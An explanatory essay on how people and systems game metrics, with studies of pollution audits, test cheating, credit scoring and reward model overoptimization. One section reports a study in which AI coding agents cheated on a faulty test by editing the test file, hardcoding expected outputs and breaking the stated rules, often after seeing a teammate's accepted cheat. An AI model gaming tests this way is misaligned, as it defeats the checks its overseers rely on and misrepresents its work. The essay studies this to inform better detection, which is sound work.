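Suppose two independent measurements, each with variance 1, have best weights of 1.4 and 1 in clean data. The more predictive one has a gaming cost of 1, the other has a gaming cost of 8, and gaming ability has a variance of 1. The best weights are then about 0.67 and 0.88, so the more predictive measurement gets the smaller weight. Ordinary methods for simplifying a model can instead favor the more predictive measurement. LASSO, which shrinks weights and drops weak predictors, would drop the second measurement first because it uses only clean data.

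Ball's scoring model, as Frankel and Kartik describe it, also has several measurements, but whoever computes the score doesn't make the decision. A credit bureau can't tell a lender to underuse its score. If the score contained only one measurement, the lender could undo any underweighting by rescaling it. With several, the lender sees only the weighted sum

S = Σₖ βₖxₖ

and can't recover the separate measurements, so the bureau can still discourage gaming through the relative weights. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a designer who does control the decision should respond less to every measurement than refitting would suggest.

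Björkegren and colleagues compared these approaches in a simulation designed to show how badly standard methods can fail. Weights fitted to clean data had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody gamed them and 3,961 when people did. Refitting to all the data so far cut this to 626 after one round, 4.4 after three and 1.96 after about 1,000. Weights refitted to only the latest round never settled. The robust weights had an error of 1.94 from the start, but this rose to 10.8 when the researchers overestimated the costs by a factor of two and ignored that one change can make another easier.

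### The Kenyan phone experiment

Designers who use this method need to know how hard each measurement is for people to change, but they rarely do. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated this in a field experiment in Kenya, where many lenders set credit limits by analyzing how applicants use their phones. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install an app that recorded data such as calls, texts and battery use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners.

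In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behavior. In others they had a randomly chosen incentive to change one behavior, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. The response showed how costly that behavior was to change. The table uses cost estimates from the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) to work out how much a typical participant would do for each US cent offered:

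| Behavior | Extra actions per week for each cent offered |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 0.5 |

More complicated measurements, such as how much the length of someone's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming about twice as easy as those at the 10th. The behaviors that were easiest to change on average also varied most between people when money was at stake. In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming destroys information because of such differences between people.

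The researchers then built two kinds of rule, each using at most three behaviors. The standard rule for guessing income, fitted with LASSO, deducted 0.50 shillings for each text sent and added 0.66 for each call made. The robust rule deducted only 0.10 for each text but still added 0.53 for each call. Their model of participants' behavior predicted these typical errors for the income rules:

| Rule | Participants don't know the rule | Participants know the rule |
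|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.88 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | $3.58 | $3.59 |
| Robust, with costs from a survey | $3.58 | $3.64 |

In the survey, people said how they would respond to incentives, and using their answers gave about four fifths of the predicted benefit of using the experimental estimates. For guessing intelligence, all the rules had almost the same predicted error whether or not people knew them, so robustness made little difference.

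In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them a standard or a robust rule and showed some of them the exact formula, with a calculator for trying out different behaviors. Revealing the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the robust rules 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2). Both losses were larger than the model predicted for income, but the loss was 59% smaller under the robust rules.

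This is unusually direct evidence, because real people with money at stake tried to game both kinds of rule. But phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the experiment didn't test predictions of loan repayment. The model also treats every change in behavior as gaming, so a designer who used it on something like studying might discourage improvement.

### Noise

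Making a rule's results partly random can also make it harder to game. Suppose the college replaces its cut-off with a chance of admission that rises steadily from zero at 69.5 to certainty at 70.5. A point of coaching then raises the chance of admission by at most 1, which is worth no more than the coaching costs, so nobody gains from it. If applicants are evenly spread, the college makes the wrong decision about a quarter of those in that range, which is a quarter of the errors it would make with a firm cut-off of 70. A firm cut-off of 71 would avoid these errors, but some qualified applicants would have to pay for coaching to get in.

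If coaching cost 0.5 per point, the range would have to be twice as wide to remove the incentive, and the college would make twice as many errors. A random rule also treats identical applicants differently. Björkegren and colleagues excluded random rules from their work because people should be able to know how a decision about them will be made.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a designer facing costly falsification often needs only a published rule giving the chance of each outcome for each final score. Under certain conditions on preferences, such a rule can replace a mechanism that asks agents for their type and recommends one definite score to each, leaving agents just as well off and the designer no worse off. Frankel and Kartik also cite earlier work by Perez-Richet and Skreta on the benefits of noisy tests when agents can manipulate them, and Braverman and Garg's argument that random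 decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the cost of manipulation.

### Secrecy and partial disclosure

Many firms keep the rule secret and refit it from time to time, but secrecy fails if someone works out the rule. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a day and vanished.

Hiding a rule can also make it less accurate, even if nobody works it out, because qualified people don't know what to show. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, credit Ghalme and colleagues with the first proof that publishing a rule can produce fewer errors than hiding it. They also cite work on people who must infer a rule from the results of others like themselves. Some groups see fewer or less useful examples, which leads to unfair decisions.

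Cohen and colleagues show that revealing only part of the rule can be best, as when a technology firm tells job candidates which topics an interview may cover. Suppose the firm will test one of ten topics, and a job is worth 1 to a candidate. On the same scale, revising a topic takes a qualified candidate 0.15 in effort, while memorizing enough to pass takes an unqualified one 0.7. Nobody passes without preparing.

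| What the firm reveals | Qualified candidates | Unqualified candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Don't prepare, since each topic adds only a 10% chance | Don't prepare |
| Two topics, one of which it will test | Revise both for 0.3 and pass | Don't prepare, since each topic costs 0.7 for a 50% chance |
| The exact topic | Revise it and pass | Memorize it and pass |

Only the hint about two topics separates the candidates. It works because the qualified ones can prepare much more easily. If preparation were equally hard for everyone, no hint could separate them. The firm also has to know what candidates already believe about the interview, and Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best hint is NP-hard when those beliefs can take any form.

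Even when a rule is fully published, people may not respond to it as the designer expects. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important. These misjudgments grew when the rule had more features or less equal weights. They can hurt the designer even if they make people worse at gaming. If many qualified people misjudge the rule and fall just short while unqualified people overshoot, the designer makes more errors than if everyone understood the rule perfectly.

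### Rewarding low or middling scores

So far, a higher score has never made acceptance less likely. Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) shows that the most accurate rule sometimes breaks this pattern. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and that choice affects their score. The designer can't see the choice but wants to reward those who comply and nobody else.

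Suppose 20 of 100 workers would take a safety course without any reward. Those who take it never score in the bottom band of a test, while 5% of the others do, and scores above that band carry no information. An employer that rewards nobody is wrong about the 20 who take the course. If it instead rewards workers in the bottom band, and this leads ten of the 20 to skip the course, it is wrong about the ten who still take it and, on average, 4.5 of the 90 who don't. Its errors fall from 20 to 14.5 because fewer people take the course.

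Such a rule is accurate because it makes people more alike and therefore easier to classify. An employer using it could even encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in another with the same goal for both. Penn and Patty identify objectives for which a rule that discourages compliance is never best. One is to require that at least a certain share of the people rewarded have complied.

If people in Penn and Patty's model can also cheat by buying a score that partly resembles a complier's, the most accurate rule may reward only scores inside a middle band, or only scores outside one. Such a rule can make cheating less worthwhile and so make compliers easier to identify. Penn and Patty prove that, for a broad class of score distributions, the best rule never needs more than two cut-offs.

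## Detecting each kind of gaming in data

A designer can discount a measurement only after learning that people are influencing it, and the score alone won't show this. A marketplace seller whose on-time rate climbs from 86% to about 95% may have forged timestamps, fooled the trackers, stopped delivering to the villages or hired couriers. To tell these apart, the marketplace needs other figures that the suspected gaming would leave unchanged.

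### Measuring the same thing again

If somebody has falsified a reading, an independent measurement of the same thing should differ from it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used this test in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there must hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report it to the state regulator. Because the plant chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor known for strictness loses business. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000.

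The researchers sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements at the same places in the plants, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. For particles in boiler smoke, 7% of the auditors' readings and 59% of the engineers' were above the legal limit. Readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, made up 73% of the auditors' total and 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors reported a legal reading 29 percentage points more often than the engineers.

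Action gaming could produce a gap like this even if the auditors reported truthfully. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could have cleaned up for the visit and let pollution rise again before the engineers came. But the engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Cleaning up for the audit can't explain why the auditors reported fewer of these, but auditors who wrote down figures just under the limit without measuring would have missed them.

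The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for a random half of the 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and had engineers repeat 20% of their readings. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more. The gap in legal readings fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't be the whole explanation. Every plant in the reformed half got all the changes, so the trial can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

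A designer can also replace the person who records the measurement. When China automated its air pollution monitors, different cities switched on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch. There was no reason for the air itself to change on those days, but reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about a quarter too low.

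Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities had underreported more, which would be hard to explain if nobody had lied and the new equipment just read higher for technical reasons. They also found that people searched online for face masks and air filters more often after automation, so the false figures had probably kept some residents from protecting themselves.

Automation may not have ended misreporting. The national program began in 2014, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared local governments' figures with readings from American embassy monitors between 2015 and 2017. They found signs that some local governments misreported, particularly on days of high pollution. The embassy's monitors were a useful check because local officials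 neither ran them nor answered for their readings.

Measuring again catches false reports and most tampering, but not action gaming that continues through the second measurement. If a seller keeps its on-time rate at 95% by refusing village orders, every repeat measurement would confirm that rate.

### Patterns that honest work rarely produces

Sometimes nobody can repeat the measurement, but the original records contain traces of what happened. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with their students' answer sheets, as happened in Atlanta's schools. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, they used Iowa Test scores from students in grades three to seven.

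Their algorithm combines two signals. One is an unusual rise in a class's scores, especially if the gain disappears the next year, when the students have a different teacher. The other is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as the same block of answers on many students' sheets, or students who miss easy questions but get the hardest ones right. If two students guess on six questions with four options each, the chance that all six answers match is about 1 in 4,000. A teacher who fills in the same six answers for half the class produces many such matches.

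Neither signal is enough alone, because an excellent teacher can also raise scores sharply, and students who learned the same material often give the same answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for both together and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. They also found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

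The figure is a minimum because the algorithm finds only cheating that leaves these traces. A teacher who changed different answers on each sheet would be harder to catch. One who spent the year drilling students on past tests would leave no suspicious answers, because the students would have answered the questions themselves. A suspicious pattern is weaker evidence against one teacher than against a school system. A closely supervised retest can settle an individual case, because students keep what they have learned but lose the points that somebody else added.

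### Days when nobody is measuring

Readings stay accurate under action gaming, so a designer has to look for it at times when no reading is taken. The Bitcoin study compared the last seconds before a bet settled with the other seconds. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared days when air pollution was monitored with days when it wasn't.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses air monitors to judge whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. Sampling every day costs about $41,000 a year per monitor and sampling every sixth day costs about $21,000, so the EPA lets many sites sample every sixth day. For years it published the sampling dates in advance. Zou used a satellite that passes over each area every day and measures how much airborne particles dim sunlight. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were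 off.

The six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn, so weekend traffic can't explain the gap. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to game the calendar:

- It was absent at sites that took samples every day.
- It was absent at monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to meet.
- Where a six-day site closed, the gap closed too, in a comparison of 490 closures.

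After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving their pollution to unmonitored ones. The cutbacks made the air slightly cleaner, but the monitoring data overstated the improvement. If a county cuts pollution by 6% on one day in six, its recorded average falls by 6% and its true average by 1%.

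The gap was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been good. This timing suggests that somebody was trying to keep the county within the limit. Local governments are plausible candidates because they know the recent readings and bear some of the penalties, though the timing doesn't show who it was. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain much of the gap.

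The EPA's inspector general later looked at data from 2014 to 2020, with mixed results. EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compares estimates of pollution when monitors were on and off:

| Monitoring schedule | Zou, 2001–2013 | EPA OIG, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% higher when off | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | No significant gap | About 9% higher when off |
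| Every day | No gap | About 4% higher when off |

The two studies used different years and different estimates of pollution, and they tested different things at the daily sites. Zou checked whether pollution at these sites followed the six-day calendar, which didn't apply to them, while EPA OIG looked at days when a daily monitor was off. A state agency could switch off its monitor when it expects bad air. This would be closest to tampering, because it biases the average while every recorded reading is genuine. But a nearby fire might also dirty the air and stop the monitor, so the 4% is weaker evidence of gaming than a gap that follows a fixed calendar.

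EPA OIG did not find malicious behavior at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses. It nevertheless stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024 and promised to build a screening tool for particle monitors by the end of January 2026.

Comparing monitored and unmonitored days won't reveal constant gaming. Zou cites research by Grainger, Schreiber and Chang on whether state governments choose convenient locations for their monitors. Placing a monitor in an unusually clean spot would not create a gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. EPA OIG describes a company in Texas that received readings from the state every five minutes and allegedly adjusted its emissions to lower a nearby monitor's readings. When a monitor runs all the time, there are no unmonitored days to compare.

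### Lunch on test days

The same comparison works when the designer can see the gaming itself. *Food for Thought* (Figlio and Winicki, 2002) examined daily school lunch menus in Virginia, where schools faced penalties if too many students kept failing state tests. Because food briefly affects how well people think, a school can raise its scores by serving a bigger lunch, even if students haven't learned more. The scores are genuine, so this is action gaming.

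The study used 23 randomly chosen districts, according to Education Week (2002). Districts with schools at risk of penalties served substantially more calories on test days than on other days, whereas districts without such schools didn't change their menus. To explain this difference, an innocent reason for serving a special lunch during tests would have to apply only to districts under threat.

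The menus are good evidence that districts responded to the penalties, but weaker evidence that the food raised scores. In districts that added calories, fifth-grade pass rates rose by 11% in mathematics and by 6% in both English and social studies, according to NBER's *Eating Your Way to Higher Test Scores*. A district worried enough to change its lunches may well have coached its students too, and Figlio and Winicki call the link with pass rates only suggestive. The method would also miss a district that improved its lunches all year, though that would be much closer to real improvement than to gaming.

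### Does stopping lies lead to gaming?

On the marketplace, audits of the delivery logs made refusing village orders the easiest way to get a badge. Whether audits have a similar effect in practice depends on what else people can do once lying no longer works.

In Gujarat, honest audits led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed both groups of plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all of the reduction was at the dirtiest plants, mainly in the water they discharged. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because once reports were honest, they gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off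 utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

American companies appear to have responded differently to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under new supervision. A company that needs another $5 million in profit to meet a target can lower its estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. Such adjustments are called accruals, and a misleading one is close to a false report. The company can also cut $5 million from research. Its accounts are then accurate, but the cut is action gaming if the research was worth doing.

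Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that companies increasingly used accruals to manage their earnings from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then did so significantly less. Their use of real business decisions to manage earnings fell before the Act and rose after it. Companies that only just met important earnings targets followed the same pattern, and Cohen, Dey and Lys conclude that companies switched from accruals to real business decisions.

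These results differ greatly in how strongly they support causal claims. In Gujarat, plants were randomly assigned to honest auditors, so the reform is the best explanation for the difference between the groups. The size of the effect is less certain. A few plants in the unreformed group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

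Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act have no such comparison group. The Act covered public companies across the country at once, just after a stock market crash and several famous frauds that might also have changed how managers behaved. Researchers also can't observe why a company cut its research budget, so they estimate what it would normally have spent and treat the shortfall as manipulation, although the cut may have been sensible. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reaches the opposite conclusion about real decisions, finding that companies used them less to manage earnings both soon after the new regulations and later on. It also finds that accrual management fell at first and then returned to its earlier level. The switch is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat.

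If both findings are right, they probably differ because the plants and the companies had different options left. A plant with an honest auditor had few ways to lower its reading other than polluting less, whereas a company with an honest accountant could still raise this year's profit by giving up something more valuable later.

Pollution measurements can also be subject to action gaming, though. Nobody in Zou's study had to falsify a reading, because it was easier to get a low one by polluting less on monitored days. Plants in Gujarat also knew when their auditors would visit and could have cleaned up for the day. But a plant that did only this would not have been cleaner in the survey six months later, unless it cleaned up for that as well. To avoid replacing false reports with action gaming, a designer should look for the next easiest way to move the metric before discouraging lying.

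### Cheating among AI agents

A designer can also set a test that nobody can pass honestly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem, so any agent that passed had almost certainly cheated.

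Vaid counts three kinds of behavior as cheating, and they don't all belong to the same category:

| What the agent did | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the test file | Tampering | The test no longer measures what it should |
| Wrote code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer | Action gaming | The code really does pass, but is no better at solving the problem |
| Adjusted a value to satisfy the test, against the rules | Action gaming | The output really changes, in the wrong direction |

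None of these cheats is a false report, because software ran the tests and recorded the results. An agent that wrote in its notes that failing code had passed would be reporting falsely. Checking the agents' statements would therefore have caught none of the cheats. To find them, a reviewer has to read the code or run it on tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Across 17 experiments, Vaid studied 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Of these agents, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% when they saw only honest work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

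Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats, nearly all of them labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. Other responses varied in their effect on gpt-5.6-luna:

| Response to a teammate's cheat | Cheated without the response | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
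| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest teammate about a cheat nobody had accepted | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |

Warnings worked much better before anyone had accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% of those who got the same warning about an unlabeled cheat.

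Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but everyone can still read the working code. In most of the experiments, rejection was also a poor indicator of dishonesty, because the automatic check rejected correct code too. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with 2 of 314 agents who saw an empty record.

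The label experiments are strong evidence about cause, since agents saw the same cheat and only the label changed. They are weaker evidence of how often AI agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The gap shrank to 39% versus 32% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

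Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings from honest agents arrive before then. Nobody has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. Until somebody does, designers have reason to hide detected cheats from other agents.

### A checking procedure

A designer can combine these methods into three checks. On the marketplace, they would work as follows:

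1. Keep a second measure of the goal that earns nobody a reward. The marketplace could count on-time parcels in each district and survey buyers, including villagers who found nobody willing to deliver. A seller that refuses village orders raises its on-time rate but delivers fewer parcels on time. If the marketplace starts awarding badges for the second measure, sellers will have a reason to game that too, and it will need another.
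2. Measure a random sample again, without warning. The marketplace could place test orders, or ask buyers when their parcels came. If 10% of reports are false, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, 20 checks will miss them all 82% of the time. In one audit in 2024, the EPA reviewed about 20 values from a California agency that files some 446,000 for fine particles alone over three years, according to EPA OIG. When a check disagrees with a seller's log, the tracker's own memory can show whether the seller edited the log or fooled the tracker.
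3. Compare periods that count with periods that don't. If every week counts toward the badge, the marketplace can announce a few weeks that won't and see whether deliveries slow down. It should make the same comparison for sellers that aren't seeking a badge. If their deliveries slow down too, the cause is probably a holiday or bad weather.

A seller that refuses village orders every week will pass the second and third checks, so the marketplace also needs the first. It should repeat all three after changing the rule, because a seller that can no longer forge its logs may have switched to gaming that the logs don't record.

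## Which Goodhart effects incentives can reach

The marketplace's checks look for sellers that forge, tamper or game, but a metric can mislead its designer even when nobody does any of these. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which relying on a metric can break its connection with the goal:

- **Regressional** effects come from noise. A designer who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest agents.
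- **Extremal** effects occur when the metric moves outside the range in which it used to track the goal.
- **Causal** effects occur when the designer acts on the metric, or on something connected to it, and this changes how the metric relates to the goal.
- **Adversarial** effects come from agents who want something other than what the designer wants.

Incentives change what agents say and do, so they can help only as far as agents' choices cause the problem.

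### Noise in honest scores

Suppose sellers differ in true quality G, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The marketplace measures M = G + X, where the error X is independent of G and also has mean 0 and variance 1. Both are normally distributed, and nobody lies or games. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for the expected quality of a seller that scores m, which here reduces to

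E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

A seller that scores 2 therefore has an expected quality of 1. On average, half of any high score is luck.

The marketplace can make its estimates right on average by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this Goodhart effect the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"), while Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because halving the scores corrects the estimates but doesn't change the order of the sellers. If the marketplace promotes the top 10%, it still promotes the same sellers, whose average quality is 1.24. The best 10% by true quality would average 1.75.

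The marketplace needs better measurements to choose better sellers. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the error variance to 0.25. A seller that averages 2 then has an expected quality of 1.6, and the top 10% of sellers by average score have a mean quality of 1.57. Incentives can help here only by paying for the extra measurements. The marketplace should arrange these before anyone sees a result, because a seller that has just scored 2 can expect to score about 1 next time and so has a reason to avoid being measured again.

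Correction does change the ranking when the marketplace has measured some sellers more precisely than others. A seller that averages 1.5 over four measurements has an expected quality of 1.2, so it should rank above one that scored 2 on a single measurement.

### Rare but enormous errors

With normal errors, choosing more selectively always gives better sellers, though not as good as their scores suggest. This can fail if a few errors are enormous. Suppose 10,000 sellers have true qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The marketplace measures them perfectly, except that a software fault adds 5 to the scores of ten sellers. The table shows the average quality of the sellers it chooses:

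| Sellers chosen | Fault hits ten sellers at random | Fault hits ten of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Top 300 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Top 20 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the pattern in the middle column is typical when the goal is bounded and the error is independent of the goal and follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the designer becomes more selective, the average goal value among those selected rises, then falls back to the population average.

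If the errors are independent of the goal, the average goal value of the agents who clear the bar can't fall below the average for all agents, because a better agent is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear it. If the errors depend on the goal, the average for those who clear the bar can be lower, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls without limit.

They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the metric and the goal have correlation ρ, choosing a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the designer should choose at least about the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

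*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normal and the goal varies more, the average goal value still rises with selection, even if they are correlated. But the paper also gives an example in which agents with low goal values tend to have the largest errors, as in the right-hand column above. The average goal value then falls toward its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At high cut-offs, doubling the cut-off reduces the average goal value to about a quarter with one heavy tail, and to about an eighth with a somewhat lighter one. A designer therefore needs to know which agents have large errors as well as how common those errors are.

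Rewarding honesty or effort wouldn't help with the software fault, because no seller caused it. Measuring the top ten again would expose it. The marketplace could also treat all scores above 0.95 as equal and choose ten of those sellers at random, which would give an average quality of about 0.97. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a related proposal by Taylor to choose partly at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring option. They note that this gives up some performance and depends on knowing which options are safe to choose from.

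### Real effort that goes too far

Extremal effects can occur even when a measure has no error in its usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Damage predictions based on those readings will be good in ordinary weather but bad in a hurricane.

Incentives can create the same problem by working as intended. Suppose the marketplace's sellers take a week to deliver, and delivering d days sooner is worth 6d − d² dollars per order to buyers. Each extra day saved adds less value and eventually reduces it, because rushed handling breaks more goods. The marketplace has data only on sellers up to one day faster. Buyers valued that day at $5, so the marketplace offers sellers $5 for each day they save.

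Saving d days costs a seller d²/2 dollars per order, so the seller saves five days. The seller really does deliver faster and reports its delivery times honestly, but this is worth only $5 to buyers and costs the seller $12.50. Saving two days would have been best, because it would be worth $8 to buyers and cost the seller $2.

Honest reports of delivery times can't reveal the problem, and a larger bonus would make it worse. The marketplace could start by paying for only one day, which is within the range it has observed. It could then raise the limit gradually while it surveys buyers. This is slower than offering the full bonus at once, but the gain at one day is already $4.50 per order after costs.

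*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version of this for agents that maximize an imperfect proxy for the goal. Unless the proxy is specified in enormous detail, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that ignores the proxy, while an agent with limited capabilities can do better. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

### Training AI systems on imperfect scores

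AI developers regularly face this problem. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to get higher scores.

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 what happens when this goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model to represent the goal and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimized answers for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the large model's score followed

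d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, longer answers may be better among those a reward model learned from, but not when they become extremely long.

More recent work shows how far developers can safely optimize against a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger model to represent the goal and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Their theory also implies that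 d² should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the gains almost as well as its square root, so the experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support this exact formula. The experiments also involved choosing among existing answers rather than training a language model.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. Their reward models were judges that picked the better of two stories, and a larger judge represented the goal. Judges trained to reason before answering agreed with the larger judge more often on existing stories than judges trained to answer at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writer trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating. With one reasoning judge, the writer's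 rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a writer reached with an untrained judge. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the writer.

A model, not readers, gave these ratings. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two kinds of writer, only 42 of 80 comparisons favored the one trained by judges that answered at once. In one setting, 94% of that writer's stories at its peak rating began with the same line, so the larger judge probably had weaknesses too.

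Retraining the reward model on fresh judgments slows the decline, but each round helps less, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Developers also commonly penalize a language model for moving far from its original behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty works if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the language model can get an extremely high score while hardly changing its behavior and without improving its answers. Capping the reward prevents this extreme case. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

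### The designer's mistake and the agent's response

Causal Goodhart effects can occur without any response from agents. In Hardt and colleagues' example, books at home predict a child's success in school. Suppose the school mails 100 books to every family. It counts the books correctly and no family has done anything to influence the count, but the children do no better. The school, as the designer, made the mistake of acting on a correlation.

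If the school instead bases admissions on the number of books at home, it makes the same mistake, but the parents pay for the books. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests recognizing causal Goodhart effects by whether they disappear when the designer only looks for cases where the metric is already high. For example, a school that quietly checked which homes already had many books would still get a useful prediction.

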